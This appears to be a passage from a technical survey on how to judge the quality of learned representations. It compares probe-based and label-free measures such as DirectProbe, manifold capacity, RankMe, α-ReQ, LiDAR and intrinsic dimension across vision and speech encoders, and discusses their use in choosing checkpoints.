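Finally, DirectProbe assigns each test example to the closest cluster and reports the accuracy. The table compares this accuracy with that of the best of 21 trained classifiers on the noun-relation task.

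| Encoder | Closest cluster | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 78.6% | 85.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.3% | 85.0% |
| BERT-large | 76.4% | 84.7% |
| ELMo | 78.1% | 83.5% |

The same two encoders are at the top of both columns, but ELMo is third in one and last in the other. On part-of-speech tagging, the two rankings are the same except that two neighbouring encoders are swapped.

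DirectProbe still trains classifiers, because it measures the distance between two clusters by training a linear SVM to separate them. It measures the distance from each test example to each cluster the same way, which takes about 21,000 small SVMs for 457 test examples and 46 clusters. It was still much faster than training and tuning the 21 classifiers, taking 6 hours instead of 31 on the slowest task. It replaces the assumptions of a single classifier with the assumptions that classes consist of convex regions and that Euclidean distance is meaningful.

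### Manifold capacity and class separation

Each class forms a cloud of points in feature space, which researchers often call a manifold. Manifold capacity extends Cover's count from points to clouds. It is the number of clouds per feature at which a plane can separate the two groups for half of all the ways to divide the clouds in two. For single points, Cover's count gives a capacity of 2.

Variation within a class lowers the capacity. Suppose each of $P$ clouds extends very far in $D$ directions of its own. A plane can keep a whole cloud on one side only if it runs parallel to all $D$ directions. This uses up $PD$ of the $d$ dimensions, and the plane has to separate the centres of the clouds in the $d - PD$ that remain. Setting $P = 2(d - PD)$ gives a capacity of

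$$\frac{P}{d} = \frac{2}{1 + 2D}.$$

With 1,000 features, the limit falls from 2,000 single points to about 95 clouds with $D = 10$. Real clouds are limited in size, so their capacity lies between these extremes. Capacity predicts whether a linear readout can exist for an arbitrary grouping of the classes, but not how many labels a probe would need to find it. It also does not apply to curved boundaries.

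Other measures compare the distance between classes with the spread inside them. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, use this comparison to bound the error of a classifier that assigns each example to the class with the nearest mean. Let $D_{\min}$ be the distance from an example to the nearest mean of another class. For a class with $N$ examples, let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of its feature matrix after subtracting the class mean. If the features in each class are concentrated around their mean, then

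$$\text{error} \le \delta + \Pr\left(D_{\min} - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{N-1}} < C_\delta\right),$$

where $\delta$ is a small probability chosen in advance and $C_\delta$ is a safety margin. The nearest-mean classifier is linear, so the best linear classifier does at least as well.

The bound can be very loose because the fraction adds up the standard deviations in all directions. In the earlier Gaussian model with 10 features and $s = 2$, this sum is about 10, while an example lies only about 5 from the other class's mean. The formula therefore allows any error rate, although the nearest-mean classifier is correct 97.7 per cent of the time. The difference between the two distances is less useful as a guarantee than for comparing versions of one encoder, provided their features are on the same scale.

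### Effective rank, spectral decay and LiDAR

Without labels, an evaluator can measure only how the features are distributed. RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed for encoders trained without labels, estimates how many directions the features use. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the feature matrix, RankMe is their effective rank:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

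Two examples with four features:

- Singular values 1, 1, 1, 1 give equal shares of 0.25 and a RankMe of 4.
- Singular values 7, 1, 1, 1 give shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and a RankMe of 2.6.

Garrido and colleagues justify RankMe, which estimates the rank of a model's representations, by Cover's count of the labelings that a linear classifier can separate. They tested it on 110 models trained by five methods. Among models trained by the same method, those with higher ranks generally had higher accuracy, on ImageNet and on other datasets. Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise against using RankMe to compare training methods.

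The four-point example shows that a high rank does not guarantee that a linear classifier will be accurate. The original points and the recoded ones are the same four positions, assigned to different inputs. RankMe is 2 for both, although a linear threshold can classify all of the recoded points correctly but at most 75 per cent of the original ones. No score computed only from the set of positions could distinguish them. A thousand features of pure independent noise also have a high effective rank, close to 1,000. Using RankMe therefore means assuming that evenly spread variance is useful and that the evaluator has scaled the features sensibly.

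A second measure, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variance falls from one principal component to the next. It fits a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, to the variances $\lambda_i$. With $\alpha = 1$ the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance, and with $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth. Its proposers argued that representations are best when $\alpha$ is close to 1. The measure assumes that the variances follow a power law, but *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) shows that in many real encoders they stay nearly flat and then drop sharply. The estimate of $\alpha$ then depends on which components the evaluator includes in the fit.

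LiDAR is designed to exclude uninformative variation. It groups altered versions of each input, such as different crops of a photograph, and calculates an effective rank from the differences between groups after discounting the variation within them. This method is valid only if whatever changes within a group is irrelevant to later tasks, which is not the case when a task depends on something the alterations change, such as colour. LiDAR also builds in a linear readout because it uses linear discriminant analysis.

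### Comparing 260 encoders

Arputharaj and colleagues tested these and other label-free measures on 260 vision models, using the encoder's output as features. Garrido and colleagues had used the output of the projector, a small network that sits on top of the encoder during training. Developers usually discard the projector before publishing a model, so someone choosing between public encoders cannot use its output.

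The table gives rank correlations with the accuracy of a linear probe. The last column is for intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe a position on the possibly curved surface where the features lie. The estimate is 1 divided by the average of $\log(r_2/r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from an example to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. An average of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10.

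| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe divided by feature count | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

RankMe had a weak to moderate positive correlation with accuracy on most datasets. The correlation disappeared or turned negative when RankMe was divided by the number of features, so much of it seems to arise because wider encoders have higher ranks and often higher accuracy. α-ReQ's correlation with accuracy was insignificant on almost all datasets.

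Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable measure, and lower values predicted higher accuracy on all six datasets. This is compatible with preferring high effective rank, because a low-dimensional curved surface can extend in many directions. But the correlation is weak for scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT), and Arputharaj and colleagues report that it also varies with the architecture and training objective. The estimate assumes that distances to the two nearest neighbours reflect the shape of the surface, so it depends on how the features are scaled.

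Individual studies also show that higher effective rank does not always come with higher accuracy. *ScoreCLR*, the method that Marouani and colleagues introduced, spreads its projector outputs over nearly all available directions. On CIFAR-10 their effective rank was 229 out of 256, compared with 96 for SimCLR and 58 for LeJEPA. Linear-probe accuracy was lowest for ScoreCLR, at 88.9 per cent, followed by SimCLR at 89.3 and LeJEPA at 89.7. However, RankMe was not meant to compare different methods, and the accuracies are close. Within SimCLR, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised the rank from 96 to 107 while accuracy fell from 89.5 to 88.6 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) also found that the order of its encoders by effective rank did not match their order in detecting disease.

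### Choosing a checkpoint

Label-free measures would be especially useful during training, when a developer has to decide which checkpoint, or saved version, of an encoder to keep. Dai and colleagues studied 16 training methods and found that segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, often got worse late in training while image classification kept improving. They calculated how well each measure ranked the checkpoints of a training run by segmentation performance. The table gives the Kendall correlations, averaged over the methods and four datasets.

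| Measure | Original form | Adapted to image patches |
|---|---|---|
| α-ReQ | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| RankMe | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| LiDAR | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues' estimator | – | 0.57 |

The original measures are useless or misleading here. They work better when computed from patch features, which suggests that part of the problem was computing them from a different representation than the one being used.

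Dai and colleagues' estimator adds a measure of class separation to the effective rank. Without labels, it treats k-means clusters of the patches as classes, and so assumes that these clusters resemble the real classes. It measures separation by subtracting the average radius of the clusters from the average distance to the nearest other cluster. Counting how many patches are closest to their own cluster's mean would not work, because k-means puts every patch in the nearest cluster and the accuracy would always be 100 per cent. The estimator weights the effective rank by how much the two parts vary over all the checkpoints, so adding a checkpoint can change the order of two others.

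Selecting checkpoints with this estimator raised segmentation performance by 3.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 points when selecting with labels. A few methods account for most of the gain. On the COCO-Stuff dataset, MoCo v3 improved by 15.8 points, while nine of the 16 methods improved by less than one point. For DINO, the estimator's correlation with performance on that dataset was zero.

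In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) ran a stricter test on images generated from three known factors. Two factors set the shape of a pattern, and the third mainly set its intensity. Kakati trained small encoders with a simplified version of LeJEPA and measured how well linear regression could recover the factors at each checkpoint. In nine of ten runs, the encoder learned the factors and then abruptly lost part of that information, or at least made it harder to recover. Recovery dropped in the same way with small neural networks and an attention-based probe.

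At every checkpoint after the decline began, eight of the 11 label-free measures that Kakati tracked, including RankMe and LiDAR, gave better scores to the runs that had declined than to those that had not. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe always selected one at or after the start of the decline. The median loss in the share of the factors' variation that the regression explained was 0.21, the same as for keeping the final checkpoint.

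An accident in the same study showed how much LiDAR depends on its groups. Kakati at first grouped images with the same intensity but different shapes, and LiDAR then rose noticeably during most declines, so a developer would have mistaken them for improvements. Forming those groups also requires knowing the factors in advance. The study does not establish how common such failures are, because it covers one image generator and small encoders, and a masked autoencoder trained on the same images did not decline.

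### The circularity of validating against linear probes

Garrido and colleagues validated RankMe mainly against linear-probe accuracy. If the two agree closely, RankMe could replace a linear probe when there are no labels, and it would take little compute. But agreement cannot show that RankMe is free of the linear probe's bias, because two measures that share a bias will also agree. In the experiments by Lowe and colleagues, I-JEPA scored higher than MAE with a linear probe but lower with an attentive one, so a label-free score that ranked the two models as the linear probe did would disagree with the attentive probe.

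Zaiem and colleagues write that the evidence for RankMe comes only from linear probes. This is slightly too strong, because Garrido and colleagues also used a three-layer network on one dataset and nearest neighbours on another, and the relation between rank and accuracy looked similar. These checks weaken the objection but don't fully answer it, because all the encoders were ResNet-50s, none of the probes could use separate image patches, and the study deliberately left out fine-tuning.

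Arputharaj and colleagues provide direct evidence that the choice of probe can make a measure appear to predict accuracy. One of their measures is the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one. Its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.33 under a linear probe and 0.04 under nearest neighbours. They attribute the higher correlation to the way they fitted the linear probe, since the condition number affects how stable that calculation is. Another measure, Self-Cluster, is lower when the features are spread more evenly over a sphere. Its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was −0.18 under the linear probe and −0.53 under nearest neighbours. Both Self-Cluster and a nearest-neighbour probe depend on similarities between pairs of examples.

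Zaiem and colleagues tested their nine speech encoders with two scores that use labels but require no training. For speech recognition, they used 10,000 triplets of recordings in which A and X contain the same sounds and B contains different ones. The ABX score is the share of triplets in which X's features are closer to B's than to A's. For speaker verification, they used the AX score, which is based on comparing the similarity of two recordings' features with a threshold to determine whether the speaker is the same.

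The ABX scores had a linear correlation of 0.67 and a rank correlation of 0.48 with the error rates of ContextNet, the second speech-recognition probe. For speaker verification, both correlations were about zero. HuBERT Large ranked first on both classifier-free scores, but seventh in speech recognition and last in speaker verification.

The agreement also changes with the probe. Calculated from the study's published results, the rank correlations are as follows.

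| Classifier-free score | With the first probe | With the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| ABX, speech recognition | −0.37 | 0.48 |
| AX, speaker verification | 0.43 | −0.02 |

With nine encoders, none of these values is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they give no reason to treat either score as a neutral standard for judging the probes. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that such scores act like a very simple probe, because they are good only when recordings with the same label already lie close together. The evaluator still has to choose a similarity function and, for AX, the weight of each encoder layer. Here both scores used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of feature vectors and ignores their lengths.

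### Scoring four properties separately

Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, propose measuring four properties instead of looking for a single score, using factors such as an image's hue or the rate of someone's speech.

| Property | Measurement | Trains a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Predict a factor from the features | Yes |
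| Equivariance | Predict the size of a change from the features before and after it, or predict the new features from the old ones and the change | Yes |
| Invariance | Cosine similarity between the features before and after a change | No |
| Disentanglement | Train a probe to predict one factor, change another, and measure how much the error grows | Yes |

Three of the four therefore depend on probes. Plachouras and colleagues chose this deliberately, to keep the results comparable with ordinary probing, but the results again depend on which probe is used. With a supervised vision transformer, replacing a single-layer probe with a small network reduced the error in estimating brightness by 36 points, far more than for most other encoders. Disentanglement scores can also change for reasons unrelated to how the encoder separates factors, since an altered image may be unlike anything in the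 probe's training data.

The separate scores show differences that a single accuracy figure would hide. SimCLR, whose training includes random colour changes, was among the better encoders for estimating brightness but did poorly on hue and saturation. Speech encoders whose features predicted the speech rate well tended to be worse at predicting how those features would change when a recording was sped up or slowed down.

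Invariance is the only property that can be measured without training, but the cosine similarity used to measure it depends on where the features are centred. Suppose each image's features are the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an image-specific vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. Two unrelated images whose specific vectors are perpendicular then have a similarity of 0.9, which drops to zero when the shared vector is subtracted. An encoder that gives every input the same features would score 1, so high invariance is good only if the encoder still distinguishes the inputs that matter for the task.
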